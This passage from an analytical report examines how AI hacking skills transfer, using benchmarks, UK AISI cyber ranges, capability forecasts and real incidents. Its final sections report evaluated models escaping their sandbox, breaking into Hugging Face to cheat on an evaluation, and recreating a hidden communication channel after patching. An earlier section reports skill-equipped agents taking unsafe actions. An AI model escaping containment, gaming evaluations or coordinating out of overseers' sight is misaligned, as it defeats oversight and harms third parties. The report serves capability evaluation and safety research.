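| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The full documentation improved the success rate by 8.9 points. Across all four groups, the *p*-value was 0.71, meaning differences at least this large would occur about 71% of the time if documentation had no effect. A test for a steady rise with more documentation gave a *p*-value of 0.25. Chacko and colleagues contrast the 8.9-point gain with the average gain of 16.2 points from skills written by people on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 84 tasks in 11 fields.

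But the experiment was too small to show that skills help less in hacking. The comparison between no documentation and full documentation uses only 90 of the 180 runs, and the 95% interval for the gain is −6.8 to +24.6 points, which includes both zero and 16.2. If the documentation had raised success by 16.2 points, from 77.8% to 94.0%, two groups of 45 would have produced a significant difference only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points would have required about 285 runs in each group. These calculations assume that the runs are independent. The 15 challenges would also be a narrow sample of hacking however often the model repeated them.

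Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that the interval includes 16.2, but they also describe the benefit of skills as collapsing in this field. They note that the interval excludes the gains of 41.9 and 51.9 points that SkillsBench found in manufacturing and healthcare. But a model that already solves 77.8% can gain at most 22.2 points, so gains of that size were impossible here. Failures fell from ten to six, which would be a useful improvement if it were real.

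Chacko and colleagues propose that skills add little when tools give an agent fast and precise feedback, because the agent can correct itself. *CTIFoundry* provides weak evidence against this, since its skills added slightly more when the agent also had better tools. Chacko and colleagues accept that the challenges may have been too easy. Testing harder challenges with and without structured feedback from the tools would help distinguish the two explanations.

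One challenge shows how a lesson can mislead an agent. The agent had to infer a secret from how long a program took to respond. It succeeded in two of three runs with the templates, one of three with the full documentation, and none of three without documentation. The lessons added in the full documentation led it towards an unsuitable technique. With so few runs, this is only an illustration.

The agent in the experiment received all the documentation at the start, so it did not have to choose what to load. It also did not add to the documentation as it worked through the challenges. We can therefore learn little from the result about an agent that builds its own library of hacking skills.

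### Harmless skills and unsafe actions

Written skills may also change whether an agent acts on harmful requests. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models skills that described only legitimate procedures. They tested the models on harmless and harmful requests involving online services, computer use and simulated household tasks. On average, success on harmless requests rose by 10.3 points. The share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action rose by the same amount on average, and it rose for every model on every benchmark.

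In one example, a user asked a household agent to microwave a mobile phone. The agent refused without the skills, but with them it put the phone in the microwave and turned it on, even though it recognised the danger. Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs with and without skills, and found that 50 of the 151 runs that were safe without skills became unsafe with them. Only 11 of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills became safe. These counts match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B.

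Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the rate of unsafe action was 43.1% without skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with skills that matched the request, so extra text alone does not explain the rise. For Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate by 7.7 to 19.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Agents also took fewer unsafe actions when given raw records of the same earlier tasks instead of the skills distilled from them.

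This is evidence about agents' tendency to act unsafely rather than their ability to do so. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because an agent not capable enough to take any unsafe step would count as safe, and a skill could make it capable enough. Counting refusals with and without skills would help to separate them. The user supplied the harmful aim in every case, so the experiment doesn't show that skills lead agents to pursue harmful aims of their own.

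Testing skills only on harmless tasks would miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues let a language model revise the skills over 100 rounds, using feedback from harmless tasks alone. Success on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions on harmful requests by another 4.9. A separate checker that reviewed each action before the agent took it greatly reduced unsafe actions, and the agent kept part of its gain on harmless tasks.

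### Testing the model and the system

An evaluator who tests a model without stored skills may find it weaker than the same model in use. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports how much the software around a model can affect how well it hacks. With GPT-5.2, better tools raised the score on XBOW, a set of hacking challenges, from 54 to 68. After further improvements to the agent, adding a memory raised the score from 77 to 85. That memory tracks facts such as passwords during one attack and does not carry skills between tasks.

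Scores achieved with a skill library measure the whole system, so an evaluator should also report the scores without the library and say who or what wrote it. In the business tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview scored 48.8% with written skills, close to the 49.4% that a GPT-5.5 agent scored without them. Anyone who copies a library to another model would need to test the new combination, because *SWE-Skills-Bench* found that a skill's effect often changes with the model and agent software.

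A library can keep growing after developers finish testing the model. Tests run only when a new model comes out would miss any hacking ability the agent gains this way. Developers who can see the library could watch for new attack procedures and repeat the tests after large changes. They would still need to test the agent's behaviour, because the skills in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would have looked harmless to a reader.

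## Frontier models on unfamiliar targets

Without controlled training experiments on frontier models, outsiders must rely on what a developer says about its training and on how well the finished model performs against many kinds of target. Anthropic gave the best-known account in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

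If this is right, what the model learned from ordinary programming transferred to attacking software. But "explicitly" rules out only training aimed at hacking. The model's general training text could still have included published exploits and CTF write-ups, and its programming exercises could have included security problems. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check how much of this material it contained. Anthropic also hasn't published a controlled comparison that would test the claim.

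OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but no security material. We therefore can't tell whether the two companies trained their models differently or only described the training differently.

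OpenAI also offers a cyber version of an older model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to TestingCatalog, a site that covers AI releases. On CyberGym, the scores were 85.6% and 81.8%. Specialised training might explain the difference, but OpenAI intends the cyber version for verified defenders, so it may also refuse fewer requests. We can't attribute the difference to skill without knowing how often each version refused.

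### Attacks on different kinds of software

Carlini and colleagues tried to rule out remembered answers by having Mythos Preview look for zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has reported. They gave the model a program and its source code, cut off its internet access, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask it to find a security flaw. It found one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and another that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. The model may still have read about similar mistakes in other programs. Most of the flaws the team describes are memory-handling errors, partly because a tool can confirm these automatically. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could check very little.

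Exploit development improved more. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

ExploitBench breaks exploit development into 16 graded capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41, while no other model using the same software did so on any. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the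 ExploitBench team checked the results.

These flaws were public, so the model might have remembered some of the attacks. This seems unlikely for one flaw. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed a possible attack with another researcher, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out that attack, although Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

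When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI took seriously the risk that the model had seen the benchmark's flaws in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model's launch. This drop doesn't measure how much Astra remembered, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit. Epoch AI notes that the flaws in ExploitBench were known or strongly suspected to permit code execution, whereas OpenAI describes the new ones only as high-severity. Comparing Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new flaws is more informative. Astra ran arbitrary code much more often, and memory is unlikely to explain the difference if both models' training data ended before June. Astra also found two previously unknown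 flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

ExploitGym is broader than ExploitBench, with 898 patched flaws in three classes of target: V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and a range of other open-source programs. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must gain the ability to run unauthorised code and then retrieve a newly generated flag, and a second model must judge that it used the intended flaw. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview therefore solved 17% of all the tasks, or about 27% of those in which Epoch AI assumes the required attack is possible.

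Mythos Preview also captured 69 flags through flaws other than the intended one, for a total of 226. Opus 4.6 captured 21 that way, for a total of 36. Excluding these flags makes sense when the aim is to measure skill with a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

The targets so far all came with source code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without it, on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models worked from the compiled program before and after the patch. Mythos Preview turned eight of the flaws into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 produced none, although it could crash the system through 15 of the flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. On 18 Firefox patches, with source code available, Mythos Preview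 built eight working attacks and Opus 4.8 built two.

Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, are a more distant target. The updated SCONE-bench includes 12 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In a simulation with eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. This gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because a few valuable contracts can account for most of it. With only 12 contracts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on similar ones.

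### Why several kinds of target matter

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview improved in all three of ExploitGym's classes, which makes narrow practice on one kind of target a less likely explanation. If Anthropic's training data happened to include many worked attacks on V8, that could explain a large gain on V8, but not one on the Linux kernel, where the code and defences are different. Gains in all three classes require either a separate explanation for each class or one cause that helps with all of them.

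The common cause could still be something other than a reusable cyber skill. Anthropic's training data might have covered all three classes. The classes are also similar, since each task gives the model a known flaw and asks for code execution, and the same agent software runs every attempt. A model that had become better at long programming tasks would improve in all three. The Windows and smart-contract results cover a wider range of tasks, because the Windows tests withhold the source code and the smart-contract tests change the attacker's goal from running code to taking money. None of these tests includes matched tasks from outside security, so they can't show whether Mythos Preview improved more at hacking than at everything else.

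Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence that hacking ability doesn't rise uniformly. Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges of three kinds. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. If general ability alone determined these scores, evasion should have improved too, since it had the most room to improve. But 22 challenges is a small sample, and one or two evasion challenges that neither model could solve would hold that score down.

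### From single tasks to whole operations

A real attack requires many steps in sequence, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the sequence. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* to measure this. Its scenarios draw on real incidents, but the company builds a new environment for each and keeps it private. The model has to decide which machine to attack next, keep track of the passwords it has found and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular says models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or repair the results of an earlier error.

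Epoch AI considers Cybench essentially saturated by Mythos Preview, but the model completed only 29.2% of its CyScenarioBench runs. Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

Irregular attributes such gaps to orchestration, the ability to coordinate many actions towards one goal. Accumulated errors could produce the same gap without any missing skill. If an operation had 24 steps and a model completed each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would finish

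0.95^24 ≈ 29%

of its runs. At 0.98 per step, it would finish 62%. The number of steps is invented, and real agents can retry a failed step, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability can double the score on a long operation. GPT-6 Astra's average on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its scores on single tasks rose much less. To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator could start the model at different points in an operation. If errors merely accumulate, success should rise steadily as fewer steps remain.

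Success on short tasks also carried over only partly to real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the "Elite" group. Irregular's predicted difficulty labels didn't match the results well. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The models may therefore have failed on the Elite group for some reason other than a steady increase in difficulty.

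The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from two cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Counting steps is useful because models that never finish can still differ greatly in how far they get.

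The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether its skills would transfer to industrial equipment. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model could carry out an unfamiliar operation. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

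AISI warns that both ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally raise an alarm.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and expected it to last. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate office, administration and research networks. Unlike earlier ranges, which had a route planned by their designers, it had no deliberate flaws. The model had to gain control of the research network's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

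In December 2026, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

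How the models succeeded is more relevant to transfer than their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, built or repaired tools and "combined what they learned across systems". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is a form of transfer within one attempt, but AISI's description doesn't separate facts about this network from methods that would work on others.

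All 23 successful runs also took place on the same network. They show that the models can attack that network reliably, but not how many other hardened networks the models could attack. Runs on a second range with the same defences and a different layout would give better evidence of a general skill than another dozen runs on this one.

An error in a router's settings also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

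Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured ability rather than what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. A typical run lasted many hours, during which a security team might have noticed the attack. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems left running.

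Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI gave them no human help, and says that better agent software or a larger budget could have improved the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of the models' ability under these conditions, but they might still fail against a monitored network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

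Developers and evaluators also use "hardened" for different things. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because the companies tested different targets and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts helped. An evaluator who claims that a skill transfers to hardened systems should list the defences that were on.

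### The dispute over finding flaws

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities than at developing exploits. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to let selected organisations use the model for defence.

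Sceptics can attribute the rise to spending. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples, which would mean that the knowledge needed to recognise them was not new.

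However, recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it. A tester who knows where a flaw is can show the model the right piece of code, which removes most of the search. A model that labels every piece of code as flawed would also recognise all of Anthropic's examples. To answer the claim properly, a researcher would have to run the small models on whole projects and count their false alarms.

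The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was noticeably better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But even a much better model would have found little if the maintainers had already fixed nearly every detectable flaw. A fair comparison would give the old and new tools the same unexamined code.

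Carlini and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels combined, which is two to four times as many as either of the other models, depending on whether their counts for the two levels overlap. At the highest level, where the attacker controls what the program does next, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and the other two models never did. Each model had the same number of runs, though the costs may have differed. These results suggest a substantial gain in finding flaws and a larger one in exploiting them.

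Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Epoch thinks this advantage probably lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better assessment of which flaws are serious. A model that can build a working attack can use it to check that a flaw is real, so better exploit development could make a model more useful for finding flaws even if it identified no more suspicious code than before.

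### What a success costs

Spending also matters outside this dispute, because an attacker can often make up for a low success rate by trying again. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average to succeed once, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*.

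In one of Irregular's code-breaking challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, which gives

3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224.

A harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, had a 4.16% success rate and cost $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved, because many attackers could afford these amounts.

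An attacker's actual cost could differ a lot from the average because of luck. An attacker who spent $224 on the first challenge would have about a 64% chance of succeeding, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance. The estimate may also be imprecise. If the 4.16% success rate came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% interval for the cost would run from about $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should therefore report the number of successes along with the cost. When a model never succeeds, they should report how much they spent, since failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after spending $2.

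Counting only the successful run can make an attack look much cheaper than it was. The run in which Mythos Preview found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues had made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so each finding cost less than that total. Xiao and colleagues report that eight Windows attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

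Like pass@*k*, the measure is much less useful when a single failure would expose the attacker. Prices also fall, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests or reporting the amount of text processed as well as the dollar cost.

A low cost per success also doesn't show that a skill transfers. Suppose one model succeeds in 2% of runs on each of 50 targets, while another always succeeds on one target and never on the other 49. If each run costs $10 and each model tries every target equally often, both have a 2% success rate and an expected cost of $500 per success. The first model could eventually break into any of the 50 targets, but the second could break into only one. An evaluator needs the results for each target to tell the two models apart.

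## How well test results predicted later models and real attacks

We can't tell from even a careful test of today's model what the next model will be able to do, or whether anyone will use the tested skill outside a laboratory. But some published results are now old enough to compare with what happened afterwards.

### How time horizons work

Most forecasts of hacking ability use the *time horizon*, a method that METR, a research non-profit, developed for software engineering. Evaluators find out how long each task takes a human expert, run a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. A usual form is

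*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% reliability, the evaluator solves for the *t* at which the curve equals 0.8, which gives *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Plotting the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates then gives a doubling time.

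The forecast depends on accurate figures for how long each task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. To make results comparable across models, AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, succeeding 80% of the time.

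Three groups have published doubling times for offensive cyber tasks. Peters (2025) published the earliest estimate in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a self-described rough research note that used five benchmarks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals, and its figures here come from The Decoder's article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

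| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

A rising horizon isn't itself evidence of transfer, because practice on similar tasks or better general ability would also raise it.

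### Forecasts that were too slow

Two models soon exceeded both of AISI's trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

We can estimate how far off the trends were by starting from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes

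log₂(480/16) ≈ 4.9 doublings,

or about 39 months at AISI's first rate and 23 months at its second. The first trend therefore put eight-hour tasks at the end of 2028 and the second in August 2027. AISI reported the Mythos Preview result in May 2026. Six tasks are too few to fix the model's horizon precisely, but the error is much larger than that uncertainty.

A government that had planned to act once the trend put eight-hour tasks within a year would have acted at the end of 2027 under the first trend and in August 2026 under the second, both after the event. A cruder rule, such as acting once horizons double in less than a year, would have given about five months' notice of Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026. But horizons had already been doubling that fast for most of the recent past, and the rule doesn't predict when any particular ability will arrive.

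AISI didn't present its trends as predictions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release about the institute's first trends report, also said they weren't predictions. AISI had also checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when one was left out. But this check only shows how well a curve describes past models, and the next two models broke the trend.

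The groups also disagree more about how capable models are than about how fast they improve. Peters measured a 50% horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025. At a doubling time of 5 months, that would have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus found a horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from that month. This tenfold gap can't all be unexpected progress, because the two studies used different tasks and methods, and Peters acknowledges giving models only one attempt (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). Two forecasters who agree on the doubling time but start from levels ten times apart would expect the same ability 3.3 doublings apart, which is about 19 months at Lyptus's recent rate.

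### The effect of a larger budget

A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens it may use. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. An attacker who pays for five times as many tokens may therefore already have an ability that tests at the lower limit would not show until a model released about ten months later.

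A test that caps computing power can give only limited warning. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attack and showed no sign of levelling off. AISI has since found that raising the cap also changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve, so the doubling time partly depends on the evaluator's computing budget. To use the doubling time as a warning, an evaluator should report it at several budgets, including one that a serious attacker could afford.

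### What tests that were too easy or too hard hid

AISI used the cap because, without it, the newest models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how quickly a model's reliability falls on longer tasks. Because the suite was saturated, it couldn't measure how far Mythos Preview had moved from the old trend. Much of the lead that Epoch AI measured came from harder tests.

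A test can also be so hard that every model scores zero, which hides progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes results on private challenges in three tiers. Leading models improved steadily over 18 months on the easy and medium tiers. On the hard tier, which requires chaining several flaws or analysing undocumented protocols, their scores stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn.

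Scores on the hard tier alone gave no warning before they rose. Scores on the easier tiers improved first, but they had been improving for a long time and didn't indicate when the hard tier would follow. Irregular could have had more warning by counting the steps that models completed on each failed challenge, as AISI does on The Last Ones.

The jump was a useful warning of later models. It showed by the end of 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models could combine several skills on unfamiliar challenges. It is unclear how much of the jump came from the models, because each data point averages the leading models of its time. Irregular credits the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and improved agent software.

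Irregular also found that the models were still held back by losing track of long plans, forgetting what they had learned about a network and recovering badly from dead ends. It warned against relying on these weaknesses because it didn't know how long they would last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack. The list of missing skills was therefore more useful than an extrapolated score, although it didn't predict when models would gain those skills.

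The clearest missed forecast was about Zero Energy, the hardened network that both Astra models later solved in every completed run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used the network. The configuration error that let the models start further inside the network than intended may partly explain the miss, since AISI presumably made its prediction for the network it had meant to build.

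This was one of several underestimates. AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still outran them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Repeated underestimates are a reason to raise the next forecast by more than the latest error alone would suggest, but they don't prove that progress will keep accelerating. AISI says it has no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but that describes only the trend so far.

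Zero Energy results also didn't help predict GPT-6 Astra's abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing the first of the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero would have been little help even if AISI had published it earlier, because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

OpenAI's own thresholds gave more warning. OpenAI says it first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and about seven months later it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". But we can't predict how long the next interval will be from a single one.

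### People with chatbots and agents without experts

A model that scores well on tests might still make little difference to what attackers can do. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this in two studies that used the same CTF challenges. In the first, people attempted the challenges with or without help from AI. Those with help had up to eight hours and chatbots running leading models from August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some cybersecurity background.

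Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

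RAND's second study used newer models, but it also replaced a chatbot with an agent and took the human out of most of the work, so the two results don't show how much the models alone improved in eight months. In the first study, a participant had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out and report back what happened. The 2025 models might have solved some of the harder challenges if they had been able to run commands themselves. Running the older models as agents on the same challenges would separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing the human.

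So the first study's results did not predict well what novices could do soon afterwards, even if the study correctly measured how much chatbots helped. The study may also have missed a real benefit, and so may the experiment by Chacko and colleagues.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled attackers can probably exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. This goes beyond their experiment, which had no defenders or real targets. They also saw one model build on another model's progress against a target. They treat this as a new risk, because attackers could exploit systems that someone else has partly broken into. It also makes an agent's ability harder to measure, because an agent that starts from another's progress hasn't shown that it could carry out the whole attack itself.

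The same test score can also predict very different amounts of harm, depending on what the attacker lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder, some of which are in place before the model adds any. A novice may need the model to supply nearly all the technical rungs, while an experienced group may need it only to work faster.

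### An espionage campaign

In the best-known case, an experienced group used Claude mainly to work faster and at a larger scale. Anthropic disclosed this cyber-espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, in late 2025. The attackers had connected Claude to their own control software, and the model automated 80% to 90% of the operations, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Irregular says Claude helped with reconnaissance, exploit development, planning movement through networks and handling data. Human operators chose the targets, checked the results and made the main decisions.

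Claude's abilities clearly carried over from general use and test exercises to real networks. It is harder to say how far any single skill transferred. The attackers' software split the campaign into smaller tasks, which may have resembled tasks Claude had seen in training. The software and the operators also coordinated the long operation, which was the part models were worst at.

Test results from the time match this division of labour, with models doing well on separate tasks and badly on long, open-ended ones. During the campaign, Claude also sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist or described a target wrongly, so the operators had to check its work. An evaluator could have expected from the scores on separate tasks alone that models would be useful to a skilled team, but would have missed that danger by waiting for a model to complete a whole attack by itself.

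But Irregular described the rise on its hard tier only after Anthropic had disclosed the campaign, so the rise gave the public no warning. The lead was zero or negative, in the terms Howe uses for his tiny models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the next case, no human attacker chose the target. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation found a way out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

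According to noze, METR's investigation found that agents with an impossible task had looked for a way out and ended up working together on an unauthorised message board.

The abilities that the evaluation was meant to measure therefore also worked on live systems outside it. The transfer was modest in one respect, because the task was still hacking, but the targets were real and nobody had built them to be solvable. We can't tell from the published accounts whether the models learned these abilities from training on earlier exercises or already had them.

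There had been a warning weeks before the break-in. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

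OpenAI responded as if the problem were a particular set of flaws that it could fix. The agents' quick recovery suggests that they had something closer to a skill, since they could find another route when the first one disappeared. This is the strongest case in the record for watching whether a behaviour persists when its surroundings change. But this interpretation relies on hindsight, and we don't know how many similar episodes in training led to nothing.

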